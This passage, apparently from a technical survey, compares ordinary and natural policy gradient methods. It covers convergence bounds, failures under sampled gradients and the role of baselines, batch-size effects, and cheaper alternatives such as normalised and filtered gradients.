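The problem is a chain of states with at most three actions in each. In a typical link, the first action gives a reward of about one half and ends the episode. The second gives slightly less and usually ends the episode too, but has a small chance of leading to a point two links further down. The third gives no reward and leads towards the next link down. At the bottom, the right action gives a reward of almost 1. The best policy takes the third action at every link.

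Passing on gives more reward than cashing in only once the links below have learned to pass on too. Until then, the gradient lowers the probability of passing on. By the time the next link down has learned, that probability is tiny, and it recovers slowly because the gradient is proportional to the probability itself. The gamble lengthens this delay because it becomes slightly better than cashing in once the link two below has learned, so it takes over much of the probability before passing on can recover.

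Li and colleagues show that the delays compound. If a link takes time T to learn, the link two above it takes at least on the order of T^1.5. The bottom of the chain consists of many identical copies of the same states, so training visits each copy rarely and needs at least S/η steps there. Ignoring constants, if the bottom takes 1,000 steps, the links two, four and six above it take at least about 32,000, 5.6 million and 13 billion. The length of the chain is proportional to 1/(1 − γ), so the lower bound on training time grows doubly exponentially in 1/(1 − γ).

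This is a worst case with demanding conditions. The theorem applies only when γ is above 0.96 and the number of states is at least a constant times 1/(1 − γ)⁶. That factor is 244 million at γ = 0.96 and a trillion at γ = 0.99, and Li and colleagues do not give the constant. The learning rate must also be below (1 − γ)²/5, or 0.00002 at γ = 0.99. This restriction is natural because earlier theory guaranteed steady improvement only in that range, but the theorem does not rule out faster learning with larger steps. Ordinary problems also need not contain such a chain. The construction does rule out a general guarantee that, at these learning rates, the number of iterations ordinary gradient ascent needs grows only polynomially with the number of states and 1/(1 − γ).

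### A bound without the number of states

Li and colleagues warn against comparing two methods by their upper bounds, since the weaker bound may just have a weaker proof. Their lower bound for the ordinary gradient makes a real comparison possible, because Agarwal and colleagues had proved an upper bound for the natural one. From a uniform starting policy with K actions, and with rewards between 0 and 1, the shortfall after T natural steps is at most

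log K/(ηT) + 1/((1 − γ)²T)

If η is at least (1 − γ)² log K, natural policy gradient reaches a shortfall of ε within 2/((1 − γ)²ε) steps. This bound does not depend on the number of states, the number of actions, or how well the starting distribution covers the states.

To apply this to the chain, we rescale its rewards to lie between 0 and 1. This halves every shortfall, so the target of 0.07 becomes 0.035. At γ = 0.99, the natural gradient reaches this target within about 570,000 steps, however many states the chain has.

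The proof tracks the KL divergence from the best policy π* to the current policy. It begins with a standard identity, the performance difference lemma. Take the states that the best policy visits, and in each one look up the current policy's advantage for the action that the best policy would choose. The average of these advantages, divided by 1 − γ, equals the shortfall. In the natural update, the advantage is also what changes the log-probabilities:

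log[π_new(a|s)/π(a|s)] = ηA(s, a)/(1 − γ) − log Z(s)

where Z(s) makes the probabilities in state s sum to 1. Solving for the advantage and substituting it into the identity gives

η δ = E[KL(π*‖π) − KL(π*‖π_new) + log Z]

with the average E taken over the states that the best policy visits.

When we sum this over T steps, the KL terms cancel in pairs, and those that remain total at most the divergence from π* to the starting policy, which is log K for a uniform start. Agarwal and colleagues show that the average of log Z at each step is at most η/(1 − γ) times the improvement in value at that step. The improvements add up to at most 1/(1 − γ), because no value can exceed that. The T shortfalls therefore sum to at most log K/η + 1/(1 − γ)². The value never falls from one step to the next, so the last policy's shortfall is at most the average shortfall, and dividing the sum by T gives the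 bound.

The same calculation covers other starting points. If the starting policy assigns probability p to the best action in every state, log K becomes log(1/p), the same logarithm as in the two-action example but now for any number of states. The bound for ordinary ascent is proportional to 1/c², and c is at most p.

The chain also shows why the natural gradient recovers. At γ = 0.99, passing on is worse than cashing in by only about 0.0025 when the policy at the lower links has settled on cashing in, but better by a few tenths once the policy there has learned to pass on. The natural gradient changes logits in proportion to these advantages, so the logit for passing on falls slowly until the policy at the lower links switches and rises quickly afterwards.

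### From 1/T to linear convergence

For a bandit with exact rewards, Mei, Dai and colleagues prove that the natural gradient converges linearly. Under the natural flow, the expected reward rises at a rate equal to the variance of the reward, which they show is at least π(a*)Δδ, where δ is the expected reward still to be gained. The corresponding bound for the ordinary flow is π(a*)²δ². Because the natural bound contains δ rather than δ², progress slows only in proportion to δ.

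For steps of finite size, one natural update leaves at most a fraction

1/[1 + π(a*)(exp(ηΔ) − 1)]

of the shortfall. The best action's probability never falls under this update, so its starting value can stand in for π(a*) throughout. The shortfall then shrinks at least as fast as e^(−ct), with c = log[1 + π₁(a*)(exp(ηΔ) − 1)], where π₁ is the starting policy. This c is a rate, and has nothing to do with the lowest probability in the bound for ordinary ascent.

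This guarantee is also loose. In the three-action example, π₁(a*) is 0.01, Δ is 0.1 and η is 0.4, so the theorem guarantees only a 0.04% reduction in the shortfall per step. At that rate, reducing the shortfall from 0.851 to 0.01 would take about 10,900 steps, but the exact formula for multiplicative weights gives about 95. Most of the difference comes from holding π(a*) at its starting value. As the best action's probability approaches 1, the guaranteed reduction rises to 3.9% per step.

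Problems with many states need a different argument, because the advantages change as the policy improves. *On the Linear convergence of Natural Policy Gradient Algorithm* (Khodadadian, Jhunjhunwala and colleagues, 2021) shows that convergence at a constant learning rate eventually becomes linear. The 1/T bound guarantees that the shortfall eventually drops below Δ/2, where Δ is the smallest loss from taking any non-optimal action once and then behaving optimally. From then on, every non-optimal action has an advantage of −Δ/2 or lower, and each step multiplies its probability by at most e^(−ηΔ/2). In the paper's notation, the learning rate η multiplies the Q-values directly.

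Linear convergence is sometimes guaranteed only after many steps. Unless the learning rate is very small, the threshold is about 2/(Δ(1 − γ)²) steps, which is 200,000 for γ = 0.99 and Δ = 0.1. With ten actions and a learning rate of log 10, the bound on the shortfall then falls to 1 after another 80 steps, on a scale where values can reach 100.

Khodadadian and colleagues also prove a lower bound for a single state, in which the shortfall shrinks no faster than e^(−ηΔT), so the dependence on Δ is unavoidable. Chi, Chen and Wei (2025), in *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, use this to explain why, at a constant learning rate, no guarantee covering all problems can improve on the 1/T bound, even though convergence is eventually linear on each problem. For any number of steps T, some problem has a gap of Δ = 1/(ηT), and its shortfall after T steps is still proportional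 to 1/T.

### Larger steps and entropy

The wait disappears if the learning rate grows during training. A very large natural step puts almost all the probability in each state on the action with the highest Q-value. This is nearly the same as policy iteration, which computes the exact Q-values of the current policy and then switches every state to its best action. Each iteration of that method multiplies the largest error by at most γ. Khodadadian and colleagues choose each learning rate from the current Q-values and probabilities so that the natural step stays close to policy iteration. The shortfall then shrinks roughly as γᵀ from the beginning, and faster near the optimum under further conditions.

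In a test on one randomly generated problem with 70 states and 10 actions, increasing the learning rate on a fixed schedule and adapting it to the current policy each gave lower errors than a constant rate, and combining the two worked best.

At γ = 0.99, policy iteration cuts the error by a factor of 1,000 in fewer than 700 iterations, while the bound of Agarwal and colleagues for a constant learning rate guarantees a reduction in the shortfall from 100 to 0.1 only after 200,000 natural steps. As in a bandit, someone who has the exact values can use them directly, here by running policy iteration. The argument for smaller natural steps applies only when the values are estimates, because abrupt switches between actions can then make the results unstable.

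Another way to get linear convergence is to change the objective. Entropy regularisation adds a bonus at every step of an episode, equal to τ times the policy's entropy, which measures how evenly the policy spreads its probabilities. The best policy for the new objective gives every action a positive probability. Chi and colleagues report a theorem by Cen and colleagues that, for learning rates η up to (1 − γ)/τ, natural policy gradient on this objective shrinks the error by a factor of 1 − ητ at each step. This rate holds from the first step and does not depend on the gap Δ. Ordinary gradient ascent also converges linearly with an entropy bonus, but the rate that Mei and colleagues prove depends on the smallest probability of any action during training.

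At the largest learning rate that the theorem allows, the factor 1 − ητ equals γ. The update then discards the old policy and sets each probability in proportion to exp(Q/τ), where Q includes the entropy bonus. This is a softened form of policy iteration, which explains the rate of γ.

The drawback is that the method converges to the best policy for the regularised objective, which can fall short of the best policy for the original objective by up to τ log K/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99 and ten actions, τ has to be about 0.0043 to keep this loss below 1. By the theorem, about 730 steps then bring the remaining error in the regularised objective below 1 as well, so the total shortfall is at most 2 out of a possible 100.

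### Policies built on features

A table with one logit per state and action is impossible for most practical problems. A log-linear policy instead gives each state-action pair a list of numbers, its features φ(s, a), and computes the logit as a weighted sum θᵀφ(s, a). All states share the parameters θ, so changing the policy in one state usually changes it in others.

Agarwal and colleagues show that the natural gradient here is, up to a constant factor, the weight vector that best predicts the advantages, by least squares, as a weighted sum of the features centred in each state. The policy update then uses these predictions where the table version uses the true advantages. If the features can express the values of every policy exactly, this substitution introduces no error. Otherwise, the prediction error limits how good the final policy is guaranteed to be.

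For a close variant that predicts Q-values, Agarwal and colleagues prove that the shortfall of the best policy found within T steps has three parts. The first shrinks as 1/√T. The second comes from the approximation error, which is how badly even the best-fitting weights predict the Q-values. The third comes from errors in finding those weights, multiplied by a condition number κ. κ is large when the states that a good policy visits rely on combinations of features that the starting distribution hardly covers. If the least-squares problem is solved exactly, the third part is zero for any finite κ.

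Alfano and Rebeschini (2022), in *Linear Convergence for Natural Policy Gradient with Log-linear Policy Parametrization*, replace the 1/√T rate with a linear one by increasing the learning rate geometrically. The rate depends on a coverage number ν, which is the largest ratio of the best policy's share of time in a state to that state's starting probability, divided by 1 − γ. The part of the bound that depends on T is multiplied by 1 − 1/ν at each step. At γ = 0.99, if the starting probabilities match the best policy's shares, ν is 100 and the multiplier is 0.99. If one important state's starting probability is only a hundredth of the best policy's share of time there, ν rises to 10,000 and halving that part of the bound takes about 6,900 steps.

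The bound with the faster rate also has a higher floor. With an exact least-squares fit, K actions and a mean squared prediction error of e, the bound on the shortfall never falls below 2ν√(Ke)/(1 − γ). For γ = 0.9, four actions, ideal coverage and a typical prediction error of 0.01, this floor is 4, when the maximum value is 10. The corresponding floor in the bound of Agarwal and colleagues is ν times lower, or 0.4, but their bound applies to the best policy reached during training, not the last one. Neither floor is an estimate of the error in practice, but even small prediction errors can make the guarantee nearly useless.

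Alfano and Rebeschini outline how their method could extend to neural network policies. This would require changing the weights so that the network's outputs change by prescribed amounts for every state and action at once, and they leave open how to do this.

### Very wide networks

Deep networks are easier to analyze if they are wide enough. With enough units per layer, tiny changes in the weights can produce any required change in the outputs on the training examples, and over such small changes the outputs are almost linear in the weights. If z is the vector of all outputs on all training examples and J is the matrix of their derivatives with respect to the weights, a small weight change d changes z by about Jd.

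For squared error, this makes the effect of the natural gradient easy to calculate. Let e be the vector of errors, z minus the targets. An ordinary step with learning rate α changes it to (I − αJJᵀ)e, so each component of e along an eigenvector of JJᵀ shrinks at a speed set by its eigenvalue. If the eigenvalues range from 0.001 to 1 and α is 1, the slowest component shrinks by 0.1% per step and takes about 6,900 steps to shrink a thousandfold.

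Squared error corresponds to a normal distribution of fixed width around each output, which makes the Fisher matrix JᵀJ. If the rows of J are linearly independent, J(JᵀJ)⁺Jᵀ is the identity matrix, so a natural gradient step changes the errors from e to (1 − α)e. Every part of the error shrinks at the same rate, and with α = 0.5 a thousandfold reduction takes ten steps. Zhang, Martens and Grosse (2019) proved this kind of convergence for sufficiently wide two-layer networks trained on squared error. Karakida and Osawa (2020) showed that, for squared error in the limit of infinite width, several less compute-intensive approximations to the Fisher matrix can give the same rate.

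The result does not automatically extend to softmax models. With cross-entropy, the Fisher matrix is JᵀHJ, where H contains the matrix H(p) of every training example. If the rows of J are again linearly independent, the same algebra shows that a natural step changes each example's logits by −αH(p)⁺(p − q), up to a constant added to all of them. This is the update for free logits from the previous section, so each example behaves as if it had its own softmax, despite the shared weights.

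The fast convergence of the natural flow therefore carries over in the limit of small steps, but so does the instability of free logits when steps are finite. The linear approximation can also fail under cross-entropy. Under squared error, the targets are a finite distance from the starting outputs, so a wide enough network can reach them while its weights barely move. But when labels put all the probability on one class, the cross-entropy keeps falling as the logits grow towards infinity, and the weights eventually leave the region where the approximation holds. Labels that give every class a positive probability prevent this because the target logits are then finite.

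The requirement on J is also hard to meet, because its rows can be linearly independent only if the network has at least as many weights as outputs to fit, counted over all training examples. For a softmax, the count is one lower per example because only differences between logits matter. A language model trained on a trillion word fragments with a vocabulary of 50,000 would still have about 5 × 10¹⁶ logits to fit, far more than it has weights. The theory of very wide networks therefore gives little reason to expect the same speedup in language model training.

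### The guarantees side by side

In the table, S is the number of states, K the number of actions and T the number of steps. Δ is the gap between the best action and the next best. All gradients are exact.

| Method | Main assumptions | Guarantee | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Bandit, η = 2/5; c is the best action's lowest probability | Shortfall at most 5/(c²T) | Mei and colleagues |
| Ordinary | Bandit, η up to 1, large T | Shortfall at least Δ²/(6T) | Mei and colleagues |
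| Ordinary | Worst-case chain, η below (1 − γ)²/5 | At least (c₁/η) · S^(2^(c₂/(1−γ))) steps to an average shortfall of 0.07 | Li and colleagues |
| Natural | Table, uniform start, η at least (1 − γ)² log K | At most 2/((1 − γ)²ε) steps to a shortfall of ε | Agarwal and colleagues |
| Natural | Bandit, any constant η | Linear, at a rate set by Δ and the best action's starting probability | Mei, Dai and colleagues |
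| Natural | Table, constant η | Linear after a threshold, at a rate set by ηΔ | Khodadadian and colleagues |
| Natural | Table, η adapted and growing | Roughly γᵀ from the start | Khodadadian and colleagues |
| Natural with entropy bonus | Table, η up to (1 − γ)/τ | Linear, factor 1 − ητ, to a slightly different optimum | Cen and colleagues, as reported by Chi and colleagues |
| Natural | Log-linear policy, η growing geometrically | Linear, factor 1 − 1/ν, down to an error floor | Alfano and Rebeschini |
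| Natural | Linearised wide network, squared error, independent rows of J | Linear, factor 1 − α | Derivation above |

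## Does the advantage survive when gradients are estimated from samples?

The advantage often disappears when gradients are estimated from samples. In reinforcement learning, training with a natural gradient estimated from the policy's own sampled actions can settle permanently on a poor action, in problems where ordinary softmax policy gradient eventually finds the best one. Supervised learning avoids this problem because the model's mistakes do not affect which examples it sees next, but noise still limits the gain. The natural gradient can save many steps with large batches, but few or none with small ones.

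### Estimating the gradient from one action

The proofs in the previous section assume that the learner knows the value of every action. In practice, a bandit learner draws one action from its policy and sees the reward for that action only. The standard estimate of the reward vector is

r̂(a) = r(a)/π(a) if the policy drew a, and 0 otherwise

Dividing by π(a) makes up for the zeros, so the average of r̂(a) over many draws is r(a). Where the exact natural update adds ηr to the logits, the sampled version adds ηr̂, so it changes only the drawn action's logit, by ηr(a)/π(a). The mean squared length of r̂ is

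Σ π(a) [r(a)/π(a)]² = Σ r(a)²/π(a)

and the variance is this sum minus the constant Σ r(a)². Both grow without limit as any action with a nonzero reward becomes rare. The ordinary estimate multiplies r̂ by H(π), which gives r(a)(e_a − π) when the policy draws a. The small probability cancels, and Mei, Dai and colleagues show that for rewards between 0 and 1 the mean squared length never exceeds 2. In the earlier example with rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1 and probabilities of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.94, it is 116 for the natural estimate and 0.09 for the ordinary one.

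Despite these figures, the natural estimate carries as much information as the ordinary one. In the same example, the standard deviation of the best action's entry is 11.6 times its mean in both gradients. The natural entry is the ordinary one divided by the action's probability, which scales the mean and the standard deviation equally. The damage comes from taking such large steps with a policy that also chooses which actions are sampled.

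### How a poor action takes over

*Beyond variance reduction* (Chung, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) studies the simplest case, with two actions worth 1 and 0. The learner subtracts a baseline, a fixed reference reward, from every reward. This leaves the average of the gradient estimate unchanged, because the average of ∇log π over actions drawn from the policy is zero. With a baseline of −1, the rewards become 2 and 1, which are both positive, so whichever action the policy draws becomes more probable.

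Suppose the better action starts with a probability p of 0.12 and the learning rate is 0.1. Each time the policy draws the worse action, the natural update lowers the log-odds of the better one by 0.1/(1 − p), which makes the worse action more likely on the next draw. The policy has a 44% chance of drawing the worse action ten times in a row, which reduces p to 0.044. Fifty such draws in a row reduce it to 0.0008. Because p shrinks exponentially during such a run, the run may never end. The policy has a 27% chance of never drawing the better action. Chung and colleagues prove a general lower bound on this chance, which is 23% in this example.

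The ordinary update lowers the log-odds by 0.1p instead, so its steps shrink as p falls. After fifty draws of the worse action, p is still about 0.08. After that, it can fall only in proportion to 1/t, which is slow enough that the learner is certain to draw the better action eventually.

Chung and colleagues simulated the natural update in 100 trials of 200 steps at each of three learning rates. The policy ended up favoring the worse action in 5%, 14% and 22% of trials as the learning rate increased. The natural gradient estimate is correct on average in all of these trials, so a proof about the average update would not reveal the failures.

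### What a baseline changes

Any baseline between 0 and 1 prevents the failure in this two-action problem. With a baseline of 0.5, for example, drawing the worse action gives an adjusted reward of −0.5, which lowers that action's logit. A baseline of 1 − p also removes the variance, because both draws then produce the same step.

Chung and colleagues show that baselines influence learning in ways beyond reducing variance. Two baselines at equal distances above and below the minimum-variance one give the same variance. But in natural gradient runs on three actions with rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0, some runs with the lower baseline settled on the second-best action, while every plotted run with the higher baseline reached the best.

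They also prove that the minimum-variance baseline can fail on this problem. It can lie below 0.7, and drawing the second-best action then makes that action more likely. A baseline between 0.7 and 1 has a higher variance but leads to the best action with probability 1, because drawing either of the other actions makes the drawn action less likely.

Choosing such a baseline requires knowing roughly what the two best actions are worth. The usual baseline is the policy's expected reward, r̄. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (Mei, Chung and colleagues, 2023) proves that with this baseline the sampled natural gradient converges to the best action with probability 1, even though its variance remains unbounded. As the policy concentrates on one action, r̄ approaches that action's reward, so the adjusted reward approaches zero and further draws of the action raise its logit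 more and more slowly.

Most of the speed advantage is lost when gradients are estimated from samples. The proven rate is then 1/t, compared with linear convergence for exact gradients. If the rewards are noisy, the theorem also requires a learning rate proportional to π(a)|r(a) − r̄|, where a is the drawn action. This restores the factor π(a) that the natural gradient removes, and it assumes that the learner already knows the average rewards. In a simulation with 20 actions and very noisy rewards, the best action had an average reward of 0.97 and the second-best 0.95. The second-best started with a probability of 0.88, and the learner took about 8 million steps to move away from it.

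Baselines have a similar effect in problems with many states. Chung and colleagues tested this on a ten-by-ten grid of four rooms, with goals giving rewards of 0.3, 0.6 and 1 and the largest reward in the furthest room. With a baseline set 1 below the minimum-variance baseline, the natural gradient learned a policy that reached no goal within the time limit. Higher baselines led to more reward, although those policies kept exploring and never fully settled on the best route.

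### The committal rate

Mei, Dai and colleagues show that the same failure can occur with any number of actions when rewards are positive. Without a baseline, the sampled natural gradient has a positive probability of converging to each action, including the worst. Ordinary softmax policy gradient converges in probability to the best action, so the chance that its expected reward falls short of the best by more than any given amount tends to zero.

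To explain the difference, they consider what a method would do if the policy drew the same action a at every step. The method's committal rate on a is the supremum of the exponents α for which 1 − π(a) shrinks at least as fast as 1/t^α. This rate is 1 for the ordinary gradient. It is infinite for the natural gradient without a baseline, because 1 − π(a) shrinks exponentially, but subtracting the expected reward as a baseline lowers it to 1.

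The critical value is 1. Suppose that all other actions together have probability 1/t² at step t. The chance of drawing none of them from step 2 onwards is

(1 − 1/4)(1 − 1/9)(1 − 1/16) … = 1/2

so the policy may well repeat the same action forever. If they have probability 1/t instead, the product is zero and the policy is certain to try something else. A method can therefore reach the best action with probability 1 only if its committal rate on every worse action is at most 1. This condition is not sufficient, since a method that never changes its policy satisfies it.

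Fast convergence, however, requires the policy to commit to the best action quickly, because the shortfall cannot shrink faster than the policy commits. Mei, Dai and colleagues derive a trade-off from this for methods that have no outside information about which action is best. Such a method can converge to the best action with probability 1, but no faster than 1/t. It can have a chance of converging faster only if it also has a chance of failing to converge to the best action.

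The theorem assumes that the method has the same committal rate on the best action and at least one other, and that no sequence of draws makes the best action more probable than drawing it every time would. A baseline between the two highest rewards avoids the trade-off by violating the first assumption. With this baseline, the committal rate is infinite on the best action and zero on all others.

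The second condition matters too, because the theorem assumes that rewards contain no noise. A learner that tried every action once, remembered the rewards and then always chose the best would be right after finitely many draws. The theorem does not cover this learner because its confidence in the best action depends on having tried the others. The trade-off therefore applies to updates that resemble policy gradients, not to every way of learning from rewards. When rewards are noisy, classical bandit theory gives a separate reason why no method can converge faster than 1/t on all problems.

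### Ways to reduce the risk

The theorem also assumes on-policy sampling, in which the policy being trained draws the actions. Chung and colleagues show that a separate sampling policy can prevent the failure. If it gives every action a probability of at least ε_t at step t, and tε_t² grows without limit, the natural gradient converges in probability to the best action. This holds for noisy rewards and any bounded baseline. One option is to draw from the current policy most of the time and uniformly at random otherwise. With 100 actions and 10% random draws, every action has a probability of at least 0.001. The guarantee becomes useful only once the number of steps is large compared with 1/0.001², or a million.

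Larger samples also help. If the best action has a probability of 0.01, a batch of 10 draws includes it about 10% of the time, and a batch of 500 includes it more than 99% of the time. But Mei, Dai and colleagues note that their results hold for any fixed batch size, so a larger batch makes failure less likely but still possible.

Another remedy is to train an ensemble of policies independently and keep the best one. If each fails 22% of the time, all three policies in an ensemble of three will fail only about 1% of the time. Mei, Dai and colleagues prove that the number of runs needed grows only with the logarithm of 1/δ, where δ is the acceptable failure probability, and that the best run still converges linearly. This method requires extra computation and a way to identify the best policy.

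Cesani, Papini and Restelli (2026), in *How Log-Barrier Helps Exploration in Policy Optimization*, keep the ordinary gradient but add a small multiple of Σ log π(a) to the objective, which penalises very small probabilities. They show that this sum equals the logarithm of the Fisher matrix's determinant when one logit is fixed to make the matrix invertible. The penalty therefore keeps the matrix from becoming nearly singular, and the method never inverts it. In their tests with 10 and 100 actions, the method learned the best action, while the sampled natural gradient without a baseline did not. However, its worst-case guarantee is weak, because the bound on the number of steps needed for an average shortfall of ε grows as 1/ε⁷, so halving ε multiplies the bound by 128.

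### The ordinary gradient can also get stuck

Ordinary softmax policy gradient can find the best action even when rewards are noisy. *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (Mei, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) proves that it does so with probability 1 at a small constant learning rate, provided that no two actions have the same average reward. The learning rate need not shrink over time, because the noise in the ordinary gradient estimate fades as the policy concentrates on one action. *Small steps no more* (2025) extends the result to any constant learning rate.

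A method that is guaranteed to succeed eventually can still take a very long time. In a test with four actions, *Small steps no more* reports ten runs of a million steps at each learning rate. All ten runs succeeded at rates of 1 and 10, but one was still stuck at the end at a rate of 100, and three were at a rate of 1,000.

Mei, Zhong and colleagues also derived a convergence rate of 1/t, but *Does Stochastic Gradient really succeed for Bandits?* (Baudry, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) identifies a problem with the proof. As Cesani and colleagues explain, the proof treats a quantity based on the best action's probability as a constant. An unlucky series of rewards can push that probability arbitrarily close to zero, which may make the bound uninformative.

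Baudry and colleagues measured regret, the reward lost by not always choosing the best action. For two actions whose average rewards differ by Δ, they show that regret grows only logarithmically with the number of steps if the learning rate is slightly below Δ, but can grow as a power of the number of steps if the rate is slightly above Δ. They ran 10,000 runs of 20,000 steps with Δ = 0.1. At a learning rate of 0.05, 0.06% of runs had more regret than uniformly random choices would have on average. This share rose to 0.5% at a rate of 0.1 and 15.5% at 0.5.

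The safe range of learning rates is narrower when there are more actions. *A Diffusion Analysis of Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits* (Lattimore, 2026) studies a continuous-time version of the ordinary method on a problem with two nearly equal actions and many much worse ones. The two good actions gain probability as the bad ones lose it, but at a moderate learning rate, one of the two gets nearly all of it, and which one is random. Regret grows in proportion to time unless the learning rate is at most of order Δ², where Δ is the gap between the two good actions. For a gap of 0.01, that is about 0.0001. *A Lyapunov Analysis of Softmax Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits* (Lattimore, 2026) proves that in discrete time, learning rates somewhat below this level give logarithmic regret.

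Either method can fail over a training run of realistic length if its learning rate is too high. Ordinary gradient descent eventually recovers, but natural gradient descent without a baseline can fail permanently.

### Learning from labels

In supervised learning, a bad step does not change which examples come next, so it cannot prevent useful data from reaching the model. The remaining question is how accurate a model each method produces from a given number of noisy examples.

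Amari's 1998 paper shows that if the model can represent the true distribution and the learning rate falls as 1/t, the covariance of natural gradient descent's parameter error approaches F⁻¹/t. This is the smallest covariance that any unbiased estimator can have, and a method that attains it is called Fisher efficient.

Martens replies that ordinary stochastic gradient descent has the same long-run accuracy if one averages the parameters over all steps. A single direction with curvature h shows why. Let x be the distance from the optimum and ξ the noise in the gradient, so that each step is

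x_new = x − α(hx + ξ)

Adding up k steps and rearranging gives

average x = −(average ξ)/h + (x₀ − x_k)/(αhk)

where x₀ is the starting distance and x_k the distance after k steps. The noise term does not contain the learning rate α. Preconditioning only changes the effective learning rate in each direction, so it cannot reduce this term. If the noise variance equals h, as it does at the optimum when the model fits the true distribution, the term adds 1/(2k) to the expected loss in every direction, whichever method produced the steps.

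Preconditioning helps with the other term, which is what remains of the starting error. This term adds about x₀²/(2α²hk²) to the loss, which falls faster than the noise contribution but can start much higher. With h = 0.01, x₀ = 10 and α = 1, it adds 5,000/k², compared with 0.5/k from the noise, so the starting error dominates for the first 10,000 steps. The natural gradient divides by h, which raises the effective learning rate to 100 and reduces the starting error's contribution to at most about 0.5/k². In this example, the natural gradient has a large advantage early in training and almost none in the long run.

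### Why batch size decides the gain

Averaging the gradient over a batch of B examples divides the noise variance by B. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Which Algorithmic Choices Matter at Which Batch Sizes?*, analyse the effect with a noisy quadratic model, which treats the loss as a sum of independent directions like the one above. In a direction with curvature h, an ordinary step changes the mean squared distance as follows:

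E[x²]_new = (1 − αh)² E[x²] + α²h/B

The first part shrinks the old error and the second adds new noise. At a constant learning rate, the loss in this direction settles at αh/[2B(2 − αh)]. If the preconditioner divides by the exact curvature, each step multiplies the old error in every direction by 1 − α, and the loss in each direction settles at α/[2B(2 − α)]. For a direction with h = 0.01 and a small α, this loss is about 100 times the ordinary method's because, as in the bandit, dividing by a small number amplifies the noise along with the signal.

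Consider a model with one steep direction of curvature 1 and 1,000 flat directions of curvature 0.01. The excess loss starts at 2, half of it in the steep direction and half spread evenly over the flat ones, and the target is 0.01. With the best constant learning rate for each case, the formulas give these approximate numbers of steps:

| Batch size | Ordinary gradient | Preconditioned gradient |
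|---|---|---|
| 1 | 105,000 | 105,000 |
| 100 | 1,070 | 1,060 |
| 1,000 | 170 | 106 |
| 10,000 | 124 | 11 |

At a batch size of 1, noise determines the learning rate, and most of that noise comes from the flat directions. The best rate for ordinary gradient descent is about 0.0032, which shrinks the error in a flat direction by 0.0032% per step. The preconditioned method needs a rate of about 0.000035 to limit its amplified noise, which shrinks the same error by 0.0035% per step. The lower rate almost cancels the gain from dividing by h. Averaging the parameters would not make either method clearly better, because the noise term alone would then be 1,001/(2k) and both would need at least 50,000 examples.

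Large batches remove most of the noise, but ordinary descent is still limited by its learning rate, which must stay below 2 to keep the steep direction from diverging. At that rate, the error in a flat direction shrinks by only 2% per step, so ordinary descent would need more than 100 steps even with exact gradients. The preconditioned method doesn't have this limit because dividing by the curvature makes all directions equally steep.

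The critical batch size is the batch size beyond which more data per step hardly reduces the number of steps. For ordinary descent in this example, it is about 1,000. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 examples per step cuts the number of steps by only about a quarter, so the run processes more than seven times as much data. With the preconditioned method, the same increase still cuts the number of steps nearly tenfold. Fewer steps save time only if the hardware can process the larger batch in parallel.

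The example also assumes that the exact curvatures are available without any computation, whereas a real optimiser must estimate them from data. In experiments on neural networks, Zhang, Li and colleagues nevertheless found the predicted pattern with two practical preconditioners, K-FAC and Adam. K-FAC approximates the Fisher matrix layer by layer, and Adam rescales each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradients. Both had much larger critical batch sizes than stochastic gradient descent with momentum, which uses a running average of past gradients.

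## Can cheaper methods remove the same slowdown?

Several methods remove much of the slowdown without a Fisher matrix. For policies with exact gradients, some converge linearly, as the natural gradient does, though each solves only part of the problem. For classifiers, Adam corrects a related slowdown on rare classes, and on one constructed problem an Adam-like rule provably beats scaling by curvature. The natural update is already easy to compute for a policy stored as a table, since it only adds the rewards or advantages to the logits. Methods that need less computation matter when many states or inputs share the same weights.

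### Dividing the gradient by its length

The simplest correction keeps the direction of the ordinary gradient g but fixes the length of the step:

θ ← θ + η g/‖g‖

For a bandit with exact gradients and η = 1/6, Mei, Dai and colleagues report that the shortfall after t steps is at most e^(−c(t−1)/12) times its starting value, where c is again the best action's lowest probability during training. This linear rate is possible because the expected reward's curvature in the logits is at most 3‖g‖ in any direction, so the reward curves very little where its gradient g is small. A short step of fixed length therefore always gains an amount proportional to ‖g‖, whereas an ordinary step gains only an amount proportional to ‖g‖².

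With two actions, normalising the gradient removes the slowdown, as the natural gradient does. The log-odds of the better action rise by 1.41η per step, however improbable that action is.

With three actions, the policy still moves in the wrong direction at first, but it does so faster. In the earlier example with rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1, it still moves to the second-best action first, and the best action's probability still falls to about 0.004. The logits travel about 15 units along the smooth path before the best action reaches a probability of 0.99. That distance takes roughly 90 to 100 steps of length 1/6, compared with more than 7,000 steps for ordinary ascent.

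The theorem guarantees much less than this, because its rate contains c. Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020) report in *Escaping the Gravitational Pull of Softmax* that normalising the gradient did not work well even in simple bandit problems. Normalising is also limited in problems with many states, because it multiplies the whole gradient by one common factor, so the policy still improves more slowly in rarely visited states.

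Normalising also works poorly with sampled gradients. If the policy draws one action a and its reward is positive, the gradient estimate is r(a)(e_a − π), and dividing by its length cancels r(a). The update then raises the drawn action's probability by the same amount regardless of the size of the reward. Like the sampled natural gradient, this method can settle permanently on any action.

### Filtering out the worse actions

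*Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape* (Mei and Osband, 2026) changes the direction of the update instead. In the three-action example, the second-best action gains probability because the worst action keeps the average reward below 0.9, the second-best action's reward. The paper's method multiplies each action's term in the gradient by a weight between 0 and 1. The weight depends on the action's advantage times −log π(a), which measures how surprising the action is. Rare actions that are worse than average get weights near 0, so they do little to raise the second-best action's probability. In this example, the method escapes far sooner than ordinary ascent.

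Mei and Osband describe the escape time as logarithmic in the initial odds against the best action. This needs a qualification, because their bound is

4K/(Δε₀) · log[π(j)/π(a*)]

where j is the action that dominates at the start, Δ is the reward gap between it and the best action, and ε₀ is the starting probability of all actions other than j. If the policy is nearly certain of j, ε₀ is tiny and the bound is large. Two actions with rewards of 1 and 0 show that this is not just a loose proof. In the limiting version, which drops every worse-than-average action, the log-odds rise at the rate 2p(1 − p)², compared with 2p(1 − p) under the ordinary flow. For small p the two are almost equal, so the time to escape still grows as 1/p. The filter removes the detour but not the small factor.

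The method still converges at a 1/t rate in the long run. Mei and Osband give a counterexample in which two states share parameters and the method can stop at a suboptimal policy. In a test with a neural network on handwritten digits, however, the method recovered from bad starting points faster than ordinary policy gradient.

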